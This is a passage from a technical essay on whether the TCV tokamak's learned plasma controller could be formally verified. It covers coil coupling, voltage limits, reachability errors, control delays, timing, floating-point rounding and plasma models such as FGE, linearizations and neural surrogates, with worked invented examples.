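The number of outputs matters more when the voltages reach the plant, because the coils are magnetically coupled. A changing current in one coil induces a voltage in the others, so an error in one command affects all 19 currents. Suppose two identical coils have a mutual inductance of 0.9 times their self-inductance, which is stronger coupling than most coil pairs have. If both voltages are too high by the same amount, the error in each current grows about half as fast as it would in an isolated coil. If one voltage is too high and the other too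 low by that amount, the errors grow ten times as fast.

A tool that bounds each voltage separately has to allow for two voltages having errors of opposite sign, even if their errors always have the same sign. Zonotopes avoid this problem because all 19 voltages can share the same factors. However, each control step adds about a thousand new vectors, one for each neuron's approximation error. Tools have to merge vectors to keep the number manageable, which loses some of the links between the voltages.

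Splitting the problem into smaller loops would help, and conventional controllers allow this because they give each group of coils a separate task. The learned controller does not separate the tasks. Degrave and colleagues report that it can use varying combinations of poloidal field and ohmic coils to sustain the plasma current, and that different combinations of coil voltages can produce the same plasma. The coil currents could therefore drift towards their limits while the plasma hardly changes, so a proof has to track the currents as well as the plasma's shape.

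The nineteen outputs are a minor problem for verifying the network and a moderate one for verifying the closed loop. No tool has yet verified a closed loop with more than a few commands, but the coupling between coils is linear, and set propagation handles linear coupling well.

### Voltage limits

Each power supply can deliver only a limited voltage, and a proof needs these 19 limits as numbers. Degrave and colleagues count voltage and current ranges among the data that one needs to simulate any tokamak, and they expect machine designers to have them. If $V_i$ is the limit for circuit $i$ and $v_i$ the network's command, the supply delivers at most

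$$u_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(v_i + V_i) - \mathrm{ReLU}(v_i - V_i) - V_i.$$

Clipping leaves each voltage command $v_i$ unchanged within its limits and holds it at $V_i$ or $-V_i$ beyond them. The verifier can add this operation to the network as 38 ReLU neurons, two per voltage, and treat them exactly. If the commands never reach a limit, these neurons need no approximation.

The limits also restrict what a proof can claim. In the simplest model of the vertical instability, the displacement $z$ follows

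$$\dot z = \gamma z + g\,u, \qquad |u| \le V,$$

where $g > 0$ measures how strongly the voltage moves the plasma. If $|z|$ exceeds $gV/\gamma$, the plasma drifts away faster than the full voltage can push it back, whatever controller is in charge. The set of starting states must lie within this distance, or the claim is false. With the same coils and supplies, raising the growth rate from 150 to 1,400 per second makes the recoverable distance about nine times smaller. The high-elongation shot therefore allows a much narrower range of starting states than the basic demonstration.

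The power supplies can stick at zero when a coil current changes direction, which further complicates the plant model. Each coil near zero current could be stuck or working, so if all 19 were near zero at once, there would be $2^{19} = 524{,}288$ combinations. In training for one demonstration, the team penalised currents near zero, and the network learned to command higher voltages when a current reverses. If a verifier could prove that these voltages are always high enough to prevent sticking, it could skip the stuck cases.

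## Does a 10 kHz loop make the proof harder?

A high control rate increases the number of steps a proof has to cover, but it gives the plasma less time to move between commands. The larger difficulties are the plasma's instability, which can amplify small errors in a computed set of possible plasma states, and differences between the network's mathematical description and the code that runs on TCV's control computer.

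### Ten thousand steps

If the network controls a shot for one to two seconds, a proof has to cover 10,000 to 20,000 control steps. The quadrotor proof in the ARCH-COMP comparison covers 50 steps, and the cart-pole proof covers 500 from a reduced starting region.

Computing time alone does not rule out a run of 10,000 steps. CORA took 227 seconds for the cart-pole's 500 steps, so at that pace 10,000 would take about 76 minutes. Each step would take longer for TCV's larger plant, but the total time grows only in proportion to the number of steps.

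However, errors compound. If a tool makes its computed set 0.1% too wide at every step and the controller does nothing to shrink it, the set is 5% too wide after 50 steps, 65% too wide after 500, and about 22,000 times too wide after 10,000.

An unstable plant amplifies errors further. At a growth rate of 1,400 per second, an uncorrected displacement grows by a factor of $e^{0.14} \approx 1.15$ in each 0.1-millisecond step. Over 100 steps, or 10 milliseconds, it grows by a factor of about 1.2 million.

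The equations that Sasaki and colleagues give for the pendulum benchmarks allow a comparison. The table uses the growth rate of each pendulum near its upright position, and assumes a TCV run of one second at a constant growth rate:

| Loop | Growth rate per second | Growth per control step | Steps | Growth times in the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single pendulum | 1.4 | 1.07 | 20 | 1.4 |
| Cart-pole | 5.4 | 1.11 | 500 | 54 |
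| TCV, basic demonstration | 150 | 1.015 | 10,000 | 150 |
| TCV, high elongation | 1,400 | 1.15 | 10,000 | 1,400 |

The TCV figures are upper estimates, because the plasma is strongly elongated for only part of a shot. The high-elongation plasma is only slightly more unstable per step than the cart-pole, because the controller acts so often. But the controller must correct the plasma for 20 times as many steps, and CROWN-Reach could not prove the claim even for the cart-pole.

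### Losing the link between state and command

An invented example with a single state variable shows what instability does to a computed set. Let $x$ be the plasma's displacement and $u$ the command:

$$x_{k+1} = 1.15\,x_k + u_k, \qquad u_k = -0.45\,x_k.$$

The controller multiplies the displacement by $1.15 - 0.45 = 0.70$ at every step. A tool that stores separate ranges for $x$ and $u$ loses the link between them, and its range grows by a factor of $1.15 + 0.45 = 1.60$. If $x$ starts between −1 and 1, the computed limits after ten steps are:

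| Method | Factor per step | Limits after ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| Link between $x$ and $u$ kept | 0.70 | ±0.03 |
| Separate ranges | 1.60 | ±110 |

This overestimate is called dependency error. *Efficient Reachability Analysis of Closed-Loop Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (Everett, Habibi and How, 2021) reduces it by substituting linear bounds on the network into the plant's equations before looking for the largest and smallest next state. The method allows bounded noise on the measurements and the plant, and limits on the commands, but the plant must be linear.

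The link can be approximate. In this example, the computed set still shrinks if the bounds on the network guarantee that the command differs from $-0.45x$ by less than $0.30|x|$.

### Wrapping

Computed sets can also grow because their shape does not fit the states they enclose. Suppose two state variables oscillate so that the point $(x_1, x_2)$ moves round a circle. A square of starting states then rotates without growing. If the tool can only store boxes aligned with the axes, it has to draw a larger box around the tilted square at every step. This growth is called the wrapping effect.

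For a turn through an angle $\theta$ between 0° and 90°, the box becomes $\cos\theta + \sin\theta$ times as wide. The growth over one full turn depends on how many steps it takes:

| Steps per full turn | Growth of the box |
|---|---|
| 4 | 1 |
| 8 | 16 |
| 100 | About 370 |
| No limit | Approaches $e^{2\pi} \approx 535$ |

When a full rotation takes four steps, each 90° turn maps the square exactly onto itself. With smaller steps, boxing the square more often makes the final box larger, although the motion is the same. This wrapping effect may be part of the reason the cart-pole is hard to verify.

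Zonotopes avoid wrapping in a linear plant because they can turn with the states. However, the actor would add about a thousand new vectors at each step, or ten million in a one-second shot, and some wrapping returns each time a tool merges vectors to reduce their number.

Merging matters less if the controller corrects errors quickly. In the invented example, a vector shrinks to less than 0.01% of its length after 26 steps, so the tool can merge it with almost no loss of precision. If the controller removes only 0.2% of an error per step, the same reduction takes about 4,600 steps. TCV may have both fast and slow corrections, because a controller must correct a vertical drift within a few steps but can let some coil currents change slowly.

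### Checking one step instead of the whole shot

The thermostat's range of 18 to 22 degrees was an invariant set, meaning the closed loop never leaves it once inside. Checking a single step proves this for any number of steps, so errors in the bounds cannot accumulate.

Suppose that the displacement in the invented example is in millimetres, and that the controller's reading of it is wrong by up to 0.1 mm. The noise then changes the next displacement by at most $0.45 \times 0.1 = 0.045$ mm. If $x$ lies between −0.15 and 0.15 mm, the next displacement is at most

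$$0.70 \times 0.15 + 0.045 = 0.15 \text{ mm}.$$

This one line covers 10,000 steps as well as it covers ten.

A moving target complicates the argument, because the set has to move with it. Suppose that the target moves by 0.01 mm per step, or 10 cm per second, and that the controller responds to the distance from the target. If $e$ is this distance, it can grow to at most

$$|e| \le \frac{0.045 + 0.01}{1 - 0.70} \approx 0.18 \text{ mm}.$$

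The moving set is only slightly wider than the fixed one. On TCV, though, the targets also change the plasma's shape, which changes the growth rate and the effect of each coil. The network's response changes too. We can therefore infer little about the middle of the shot from a one-step check at the start.

The verifier can instead use a sequence of sets $S_0, S_1, \dots, S_N$, fixed in advance along the planned shot. It has to prove that every state in $S_k$ leads to a state in $S_{k+1}$. A one-second shot takes 10,000 checks, but errors still do not accumulate because each check starts from a set chosen beforehand. The checks can also run in parallel. If each took a minute on one core, 64 cores would finish in about two and a half hours. The verifier could also treat time as a variable and cover many steps in one check.

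Finding the sets is the hard part. Each must be wide enough to contain the effects of noise and narrow enough for the bounds on the network to be tight. Such sets may not exist for quantities the controller does not hold steady, possibly including the coil currents. If the network let a current drift by 0.1 A per step, the change over one second could reach 1,000 A. A proof would then have to bound the total drift over the shot or show that the network corrects it.

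A proof can also treat long-run safety separately from the network. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024) use differential dynamic logic, a formal logic for systems that combine computer decisions with continuous motion. They first prove that the plant stays safe forever if every command obeys a certain rule. A network verifier then checks that the network's commands obey it, which is an open-loop claim. For TCV, someone would have to find a rule for the 19 coupled voltages that keeps the plasma safe and that the trained network follows.

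### Between two commands

The simulator in which the actor trained advances in steps of 0.02 milliseconds. For each command, Degrave and colleagues computed five steps with the requested voltages held constant, and checked the termination conditions at the intermediate steps as well. A proof also has to cover the time between commands, because a plasma can leave the safe set and return before the next measurement.

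The high rate helps here because an uncorrected displacement grows by 15% between commands, whereas at 1 kHz it would quadruple. Short steps also make the plant easier to enclose. Over 0.1 milliseconds, the first two terms of the series for the growth factor give 1.14 and the first three give 1.1498, against a true value of 1.150. Over a millisecond, the first three terms give 3.38, against 4.06. A Taylor model can therefore use a short polynomial for each TCV step.

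Delays use up part of this advantage. In training, the network computed each command from the measurements of the previous step. The team also added a fixed delay to the sensor signals, to represent their filtering, and another to the power supplies, using values that they identified from data. In the invented example, a delay of $m$ steps gives

$$x_{k+1} = 1.15\,x_k - 0.45\,x_{k-m}.$$

The long-run factor per step comes from the largest root of $\lambda^{m+1} - 1.15\lambda^m + 0.45 = 0$:

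| Delay | Long-run factor per step | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70 | Stable |
| One step | 0.67 | Stable, with an oscillation |
| Two steps | 0.93 | Barely stable |
| Three steps | 1.03 | Unstable |

The controller reduces a displacement by 30% per step without delay, but loses the plasma with a delay of 0.3 milliseconds. A proof that left out the delays could therefore be sound for its model but still reach a false conclusion about TCV.

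To include a delay, the verifier adds past values to the state. If a voltage command takes two steps to reach the coils, the state needs the last two sets of 19 commands, which adds 38 numbers. If the controller uses old measurements, the state also needs past states of the plant. These additions are a moderate burden for set propagation, because the past values share their uncertainties with values that the tool already tracks, but a much larger one for certificates that rely on splitting the state space.

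A delay that is not a multiple of 0.1 milliseconds makes the voltage change partway through a control step, so the tool has to split the step there. If the delay varies, the proof has to cover a range of delays, because separate proofs for each fixed value would not cover changes from one value to another. Degrave and colleagues call their power-supply model a conservative approximation of the real supplies, but a proof would need measured limits on how much the real delay can vary.

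### Meeting the deadline

The closed-loop proof assumes that a new command arrives every 0.1 milliseconds, so the network must never take longer than its 50 microseconds.

The team compiled the network with tfcompile, which turns a TensorFlow network into machine code before it runs. They also made the network small enough to run from the processor's L2 cache, which is faster than main memory. If each weight takes four bytes, the deployed network's weights fill about one megabyte.

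Degrave and colleagues write that the compiled code is "guaranteed to run within this time window". The evidence they describe is an extensive automated benchmark that every compiled network had to pass before deployment. The benchmark shows that the deadline held in the runs they timed, but it does not establish an upper limit on execution time for all runs.

Suppose a benchmark timed a million independent runs and none finished late. The 95% confidence upper bound on the rate of late runs would be about three in a million, so the chance of at least one late command in 10,000 steps could still be as high as 3%.

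A worst-case analysis would instead calculate an upper limit on the running time from the machine code and a model of the processor. It must cover every possible state of the cache and every interruption by other programs. The actor suits this analysis because it performs almost the same operations whatever the measurements are. The surrounding control system may be harder to analyse because it can compete with the actor for the cache and the processor.

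Engineers could also allow for occasional late commands in the closed-loop proof. The plant model would let the power supplies hold the previous voltage for one extra step, for example at most once in any 20 steps. This would make the proof harder, but a much weaker timing guarantee would be enough.

### The code is not the network in the proof

Most verifiers treat a network as a function of real numbers, but a computer rounds after almost every operation. For example, computing $2^{24} + 1 - 2^{24}$ from left to right gives 0 in single precision (32 bits per number) and 1 in double precision (64 bits). The order matters too, because subtracting the two large numbers first gives 1 in either format.

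Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, turned such differences into attacks. They gave an image classifier extra neurons that respond to the precision or order of its calculations and trigger a hidden change in behaviour. One version classified 98.11% of test images correctly in double precision and 0.11% in single precision. They then tested eight verifiers in ten configurations, including β-CROWN, part of the alpha-beta-CROWN verifier. Every configuration missed the attack based on precision and the hardest attack based on order.

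These networks were built to deceive, and nobody has suggested that the TCV actor contains anything similar. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, also looked at ordinary networks, testing a certifier meant to prove that small changes to an image cannot change its classification. For three normally trained networks in single precision, he found false certificates only for changes of between about $4 \times 10^{-8}$ and $2 \times 10^{-6}$. His search found none at the sizes people normally test, between 0.141 and 0.3.

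He then added a very large constant to the neurons of one layer and cancelled it in the next. In exact arithmetic, this hardly changes the network. In single precision, the large numbers made the rounding errors about a million times larger, and 24 of 9,549 certificates for the handwritten-digit network were false. The certifier couldn't detect the difference because it did not examine the rounding.

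Rounding is probably a small problem for TCV, but a proof must bound the error. Single precision rounds each operation with a relative error of at most about $6 \times 10^{-8}$. When a neuron adds 256 products, the worst-case error is therefore roughly $1.5 \times 10^{-5}$ of the sum of their absolute values. Later layers can increase the error, especially if LayerNorm divides by a small standard deviation.

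If someone proved that rounding changes a command by at most $\varepsilon$, the closed-loop proof could treat the rounding error as one more disturbance. In the invented example, this disturbance would widen the invariant set by $\varepsilon/0.30$ on each side. Teuber, Lohar and Beckert (2025), in *Of Good Demons and Bad Angels*, allow for such errors in proofs that cover unlimited running time. They describe control as a game in which one player chooses the commands and an opponent introduces errors in sensing, actuation and computation. The proof must show that the system stays safe whatever the opponent does within its limits.

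TCV still lacks a proved value of $\varepsilon$ for the compiled actor. Murray's method calculates such limits, but it assumes that each activation function acts on one number at a time and adds no rounding error. As it stands, the method covers none of the actor's nonlinear layers, because LayerNorm combines several numbers, and tanh and ELU contain exponentials that computers approximate.

The way TCV runs its network makes the task easier, however. Szász and colleagues conclude that a verifier can be sound for deployed code if the calculation always runs in the same order and the verifier matches that order, precision and rounding exactly. A compiled program on one processor can meet this condition if it does not divide the sums among parallel threads in a varying order. The analysis would have to use the machine code on TCV's control computer, because its processor architecture differs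 from that of the hardware used for training.

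## Is there a plasma model that a verifier can use?

A closed-loop verifier needs equations for the plant that it can bound over a whole set of states. FGE, the simulator used to train the TCV network, models the plasma in detail, but not in that form. Simpler models have the right form, but nobody appears to have proved a limit on how far they can differ from the real plasma.

### The equations

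FGE treats the tokamak as a set of coupled electrical circuits. For the coils and the vessel, Heiß, Merle and colleagues (2025), in *FGE*, give the equation

$$M_{ee}\,\dot I_e + M_{ey}\,\dot I_y + R_e I_e = \begin{pmatrix} V_a \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The equation has one row for each conductor, and a dot means a rate of change. $I_e$ lists the currents in the coils and the vessel. $I_y$ lists the currents in the plasma, which FGE represents as thin rings of current at the points of a grid. The matrices $M_{ee}$ and $M_{ey}$ hold the mutual inductances, which determine how much voltage a changing current in one conductor induces in another, and $R_e$ holds the resistances. $V_a$ lists the coil voltages. The vessel's rows have zero on the right-hand side because no power supply drives the vessel.

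For the plasma, FGE requires the magnetic force to balance the pressure at every moment. This is the Grad–Shafranov equation:

$$\Delta^*\psi = -4\pi^2\big(\mu_0 R^2\, p'(\psi) + T\,T'(\psi)\big), \qquad \Delta^*\psi = \frac{\partial^2\psi}{\partial R^2} - \frac{1}{R}\frac{\partial\psi}{\partial R} + \frac{\partial^2\psi}{\partial Z^2}.$$

$R$ is the distance from the axis of the ring and $Z$ is the height. The poloidal flux $\psi$ at a point is the magnetic flux through the horizontal circle around the axis that passes through that point. Its contour lines are cross-sections of nested magnetic surfaces, and the last closed contour is the plasma's boundary. $p$ is the pressure, $T$ is $R$ times the toroidal field, primes mean derivatives with respect to $\psi$, and $\mu_0$ is the magnetic constant. The right-hand side is proportional to $R$ times the current density in the plasma and is zero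 in the empty space around it.

The equation does not determine how pressure and current vary from the centre of the plasma to its edge. FGE represents $p'$ and $TT'$ as weighted sums of fixed functions of $\psi$. In the 2022 training set-up, these functions were polynomials. Three conditions determined their weights, one each on the total plasma current $I_p$, the normalised pressure $\beta_p$ and the safety factor on the axis $q_A$.

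The last equation treats the plasma as a single circuit:

$$R_p\,(I_p - I_{ni}) = -M_{pe}\,\dot I_e - L_p\,\dot I_p.$$

$L_p$ is the plasma's self-inductance, $M_{pe}$ its mutual inductance with each of the other conductors, and $R_p$ its resistance. $I_{ni}$ is any current that heating systems drive without induction. Heiß and colleagues list several versions of this equation. The one given here fits the description by Degrave and colleagues, who name $R_p$ and $L_p$ as its free parameters. The droplet experiment used an older version and assumed a plasma without pressure, so a proof about that experiment would need its own plant model.

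### A hundred states and 1,820 grid points

The vessel is continuous metal, so the number of vessel states is a modelling choice. FGE divides the vessel into thin rings and can regroup their currents into eigenmodes, which are patterns of current that each decay at their own rate. The user may then drop the patterns that decay fastest. Heiß and colleagues kept 80 when they simulated TCV shot 61400 again from its records. With that choice, the plant has the following states:

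| State | Number |
|---|---|
| Coil currents | 19 |
| Vessel eigenmodes | 80 |
| Plasma current | 1 |
| Total | 100 |

The 2022 training may have used a different number of vessel modes. Either way, the plant has several times as many states as the 12-state quadrotor, the largest plant in the ARCH-COMP proofs, even before adding states for delays.

A prover can bound the error from dropping vessel modes. If a mode has resistance $r$ and the voltage induced in it never exceeds $v$, its current never exceeds $v/r$, as long as it starts below that value. The prover can then treat the field from the dropped modes as a small disturbance.

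The standard TCV grid has 28 × 65 = 1,820 points, about 2 cm apart. The 100 currents determine the fluxes at these points once $\beta_p$ and $q_A$ are given, so the fluxes are not additional states. But FGE has to solve for them again at every 0.02-millisecond step, along with 99 conductor currents and three profile weights, for a total of about 1,900 unknowns.

### Why reachability tools cannot read it

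Tools such as CORA and CROWN-Reach take an explicit differential equation, $\dot x = f(x, u)$, in which a formula gives the rate of change for any state and command. FGE has the form $F(x, \dot x, u) = 0$, and part of $F$, the force balance that the plasma must satisfy at every instant, contains no rates of change. One therefore has to solve for the equilibrium before computing how the currents change.

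FGE solves its equations with Newton's method. It guesses a solution and calculates the residual, the amount by which the equations fail to hold. It then uses the equations' derivatives to improve the guess, and repeats until the residual falls below a set tolerance.

A made-up equation with one unknown shows the difficulties this causes. Let $x$ stand for the currents and $y$ for the flux, with

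$$y = x + \tfrac14 y^2, \qquad \text{so} \qquad y = 2 \pm 2\sqrt{1-x}.$$

The last column of the table shows how wrong the lower solution can be if the solver stops at a residual of 0.0001.

| $x$ | Solutions for $y$ | Error at a residual of 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 and 4 | 0.0001 |
| 0.99 | 1.8 and 2.2 | 0.001 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.02 |
| 1.01 | None | |

**Tolerance.** In the example, the same tolerance allows an error 200 times as large at $x = 1$ as at $x = 0$. At $x = 1.00005$ the solver would accept $y = 2$, although the equation has no solution there. Tracey and colleagues loosened FGE's tolerance from $10^{-8}$ to $10^{-4}$, which made training two to three times as fast without significantly affecting the simulated control. In Heiß and colleagues' tests, the same change cut the average number of Newton iterations per step from 2.1 to 1.2. These results suggest that the tolerance matters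 little in ordinary conditions, but they do not bound the error in the flux. Such a bound depends on how close the plasma is to losing its equilibrium, as it depends on $x$ in the example.

Anyone writing a proof therefore has to decide whether it covers the continuous equations, the equations as discretized on the grid, or the numbers that the code returns. FGE also introduces a time-step error because it calculates each step from the rates of change at the end of that step. At a growth rate of 1,400 per second, this overstates the growth over one control cycle by about 0.2%.

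FGE has to solve for the plasma's boundary and current together, because the current flows only inside the boundary, and the boundary is a contour of the flux that the current helps to produce. At each evaluation, the code searches the grid for X-points and for points where the plasma might touch the wall, and selects the one that defines the boundary. A verifier would have to bound the results of this search for many plasmas at once. Some grid points near the edge would lie inside the boundary for some of these plasmas and outside it for others.

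**Limited and diverted plasmas** follow different equations. If the flux is highest at the plasma's centre, its value on the boundary is the larger of two candidates:

$$\psi_B = \max(\psi_{\text{wall}},\, \psi_X),$$

where $\psi_{\text{wall}}$ is the highest flux on the wall and $\psi_X$ the flux at the X-point. When the plasma changes from limited to diverted, $\psi_B$ does not jump, but its response to the coils does. Suppose that raising a certain coil current by one unit raises $\psi_{\text{wall}}$ by 2 and lowers $\psi_X$ by 1. The same change in current then moves the boundary flux in opposite directions before and after the transition. The basic demonstration in 2022 crossed this transition twice. A verifier can split the two cases, as it splits a ReLU neuron, but only if it can bound both fluxes.

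According to Wang and colleagues, the Grad–Shafranov equation can have more than one solution, although tokamak modellers usually assume that it has only one. If two equilibria fit the same 100 currents, those currents do not determine what the plasma does next, and the function $F$ in the closed-loop claim is not well defined.

### Bounding the solver itself

Mathematicians have a method for this kind of problem, the interval Newton method. To show that $G(y) = 0$ has exactly one solution in an interval $Y$ with midpoint $m$, one computes

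$$N = m - \frac{G(m)}{G'(Y)},$$

where $G'(Y)$ is the range of slopes that $G$ has on $Y$. If $N$ lies inside $Y$, there is exactly one solution in $Y$, and it also lies in $N$.

In the made-up equation, $G(y) = y - x - y^2/4$. If $x$ ranges from 0 to 0.1 and $Y$ from −0.1 to 0.2, the slopes lie between 0.9 and 1.05, and $N$ runs from about −0.005 to 0.107. Since $N$ lies inside $Y$, this proves that every such $x$ has exactly one solution in $Y$. $N$ also encloses the true range of solutions, 0 to 0.103, quite tightly. The proof does not exclude the other solution near 4, but a plasma that changes continuously can't jump there while the solution it follows stays isolated.

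For FGE, the calculation would involve about 1,900 unknowns, a boundary that cuts through grid cells, and a new set of states at every step. The code by Heiß and colleagues would help because it contains exact formulas for the derivatives of all its equations. But those formulas are for one plasma at a time, and somebody would have to extend them to sets of plasmas.

### Whether outsiders can obtain FGE

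It is unclear whether FGE is publicly available. The original code, built to design and test controllers, comes from Carpanese's doctoral thesis at EPFL, *Development of free-boundary equilibrium and transport solvers for simulation and real-time interpretation* (2021). FGE is now part of MEQ, a suite of programs written mostly in Matlab, with core functions in compiled C. Teams working on other tokamaks, including SPARC in the United States and MAST Upgrade (MAST-U) in Britain, have used it.

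A group without access to the training simulator could still attempt a proof, because any plant model that covers TCV's behaviour would do. It could start from the published equations, which are detailed enough, or from a related program such as FreeGSNKE, a Python code that also builds on Carpanese's work. In either case, the group would need TCV's coil and vessel data.

### Linearization

FGE can also produce a much simpler model of the plasma near a chosen equilibrium. It replaces the force balance by its linear approximation, solves this for the change in flux, and substitutes the result into the circuit equations. The flux then disappears, which leaves

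$$\dot{\delta x} = A\,\delta x + B\,\delta u, \qquad y = C\,\delta x + y_0.$$

Here $\delta x$ is the change in the roughly 100 currents from their equilibrium values, $\delta u$ the change in the voltages and other inputs, $y$ the sensor readings, and $y_0$ the readings at equilibrium. The matrices $A$, $B$ and $C$ do not get larger when the grid is refined. The vertical growth rates in the 2022 work come from such a model. Each is the rate at which the model's unstable pattern of currents grows.

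This form suits set propagation because zonotopes handle linear plants exactly and the matrix $C$ is the linear map from states to readings that the network verifier needs. A proof would show that the loop stays on target for a plasma that behaves exactly as the linear model predicts.

Heiß and colleagues compared a linear plasma model with a full simulation. They simulated a diverted plasma in a fictitious tokamak for 100 milliseconds, with a feedback controller, and kicked it vertically by briefly applying a high voltage to one coil. The linear model matched the full simulation almost exactly for small displacements. A significant mismatch appeared when a kick moved the plasma far enough to make it limited, and shrank when the plasma returned. The test covers only one equilibrium and a few kicks, but it confirms that a linear model fails at the transition from diverted to limited.

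To make the linear model sound, the prover has to add the neglected terms as a disturbance and bound them. The invented loop from the discussion of the control rate shows how much this matters. Its controller multiplied a displacement by 0.70 at each step, and noise added up to 0.045 mm. Suppose that a displacement of $x$ millimetres also causes a linearization error of up to $c\,x^2$. Displacements of up to $X$ stay within $X$ if

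$$0.70\,X + 0.045 + c\,X^2 \le X.$$

For $c = 0.4$, any $X$ between about 0.21 and 0.54 mm works. A narrower range cannot contain the noise, and a wider one lets the linearization error grow too large. For $c = 0.6$, no range works, so the proof fails even though the controller is the same.

So the prover needs a value for $c$, and nobody appears to have proved one for TCV. A proof has to bound the curvature of the equilibrium solution over the whole region. That requires something like the interval Newton method, but only once per region, before the closed-loop proof starts.

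A linear model around one equilibrium is also not enough for a shot that changes the plasma's shape. *Real-time virtual circuits for plasma shape control via neural network emulators* (Ross, Holt and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem on MAST-U. The shape controller there uses a few linear models that engineers calculate before the shot, and it performs worse as the plasma moves away from the equilibria used to calculate them. A proof for TCV would need a sequence of linear models along the planned shot, each with its own error bound.

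The matrix $A$ is uncertain. Heiß and colleagues compared FGE's growth rates with those of KINX, an established stability code, for four plasmas. The codes found unstable motions of the same form and largely agreed on their growth rates, but KINX gave lower rates for a plasma with negative triangularity and for a fictitious double plasma. Heiß and colleagues suspect that these gaps come from differences in resolution and in the treatment of the vessel, and they do not regard KINX as a definitive reference. A careful proof would therefore cover a range of growth rates at each equilibrium.

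### A plasma that moves but does not deform

A cruder physical model treats the plasma as a rigid set of current rings that can move but cannot change shape. Vertical force balance then requires $\sum_j (\partial M_{pj}/\partial z)\, I_j = 0$, where $z$ is the plasma's height, $I_j$ the current in conductor $j$, and $M_{pj}$ its mutual inductance with the plasma. The condition holds at all times, so its rate of change is zero as well:

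$$\sum_j \left( \frac{\partial M_{pj}}{\partial z}\,\dot I_j + \frac{\partial^2 M_{pj}}{\partial z^2}\, I_j\,\dot z \right) = 0.$$

Together with the circuit equations, this gives linear equations for all the rates of change. Inverting one matrix solves them, so the model is an explicit differential equation. The inductances come from known formulas, and the model needs no iterative solver or search for the plasma boundary.

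With this model, a tool could try to prove that the plasma's height and the coil currents stay within limits, but it couldn't prove anything about elongation, X-points or the plasma's outline. Even the claim about height would be doubtful for the real machine, because the network reacts to all its magnetic readings, and a plasma that deforms produces different readings from one that only moves.

The rigid model still lacks a bound on how much plasma deformation changes the forces and the sensor readings. The effect might be small while the targets are constant, but it can't be small while the network is elongating the plasma. The rigid model is therefore most useful for practising the proof on TCV's actual network and voltages, and the result would not yet apply to a real shot.

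### Neural surrogates

A neural network can learn to imitate the equilibrium solver. The trained network is an explicit formula, so a verifier can join it to the actor and bound the two as one larger network.

Ross and colleagues trained such networks for MAST-U. They used FreeGSNKE to generate 1,676,423 equilibria, starting from 3,999 equilibria in 33 past shots. The networks predict seven measures of the plasma's shape from 17 inputs (12 coil currents, the plasma current and four profile parameters). Ross and colleagues tested them extensively and report high accuracy.

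Testing the networks on sampled equilibria does not bound their error between samples, and the samples are sparse. If the 1.7 million equilibria were spread evenly over the 17 dimensions, there would be only about 2.3 along each one. Ross and colleagues concentrated them in the regions that matter for control, which improves accuracy there but does not bound the error. Their networks also leave out the vessel currents, which a plant model for TCV would have to include.

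*Evaluation and Verification of Physics-Informed Neural Models of the Grad-Shafranov Equation* comes closest to verifying a surrogate. It trained a network of about 1,000 parameters on the Grad–Shafranov equation and checked it with Marabou, a general-purpose neural network verifier. It simplified the problem by holding the profile terms $p'$ and $TT'$ constant, which makes the equation linear and gives it exact solutions, and by using a formula to fix the boundary as a D shape in advance.

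In one test, Marabou had to find the plasma's magnetic axis, the innermost point of the nested surfaces, from its flux value. Searching the whole region at once took 17,642 seconds, almost five hours. Dividing the region into eight strips cut the total to 2,678 seconds, nearly all of it spent on the strip that contains the axis.

The second test, which was closer to a useful property, checked whether the predicted axis stayed near its expected position as the elongation varied from 1.0 to 3.0. The researchers split this range into intervals of 0.1 and fitted a straight line to the network's flux at the axis in each interval. They then used Marabou to search outside a small region around the expected axis for any point where the flux was as extreme as the fitted value. The whole search took about two minutes and found none. For elongations between 4.0 and 4.5, outside the training range, Marabou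 found such points in every interval.

This result applies only to the network, and only for one triangularity and one width. It is also slightly weaker than a proof that the axis stays in the region, because the fitted line comes from samples and the network's true extreme may lie just short of it. A surrogate could also have its axis in the right place and still give the wrong flux elsewhere. A related network in the same study, which takes points on the boundary as inputs, had typical errors of about 2% and maximum errors of 7 to 10% on new shapes within its training range.

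For this simplified equation, the missing error bound is within reach. Suppose a verifier shows that the network's flux satisfies the equation to within $\rho$ at every point inside the plasma and is within $b$ of the correct value on the boundary. Let $e$ be the error in the flux and $h$ the plasma's half-height. The function

$$w = \frac{\rho\,(h^2 - Z^2)}{2} \pm e$$

then has $\Delta^* w \le 0$ everywhere inside. By the maximum principle, a standard theorem about equations of this type, $w$ takes its smallest value on the boundary, where it is at least $-b$. It follows that

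$$|e| \le b + \frac{\rho h^2}{2}$$

at every point. In the study's units, a plasma with elongation 1.7 has a half-height of 0.544. With $\rho = 0.01$ and $b = 0.001$, the error is at most about 0.0025, compared with a flux of 0.038 at the axis.

On TCV the current depends on the flux, so an error in the flux changes the right-hand side of the equation too. If it changes it by at most $K$ times the error, the same argument gives

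$$|e| \le \frac{b + \rho h^2/2}{1 - K h^2/2},$$

but only when $K h^2/2$ is less than 1. For larger $K$ the argument gives no bound, and the equation may then have several solutions. TCV's boundary also moves with the flux, which this argument doesn't allow for. A surrogate of the TCV plasma would therefore need a stronger theorem, or a separate interval Newton calculation that checks its output.

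### What the model leaves out of the machine

Even a perfect enclosure of FGE would only support a proof about FGE's equations, not about the real plasma. The 2022 shots suggest that these equations are accurate enough for training, but training needs less accuracy than a proof because feedback corrects many modelling errors on the machine, even when their size is unknown.

The best published comparison between FGE and TCV shows the same effect. Heiß and colleagues simulated shot 61400 from 0.1 to 1.8 seconds, and the plasma's shape and position were nearly identical to those in the experiment. The test was demanding because the shot included heating and a change from limited to diverted. However, the simulation included the feedback controller, which would pull the plasma back to its target even if the model were somewhat wrong. The researchers also set the plasma's pressure and one measure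 of its current distribution to values that LIUQE had reconstructed, and LIUQE is not a fully independent check because it shares many low-level functions with FGE.

A stricter comparison would start FGE from a measured state, apply the recorded voltages for one control step and compare the result with the next measurements. Repeating this over many shots would show how large a disturbance the plant model needs to include, though the estimate could still be too small for shots outside that data.

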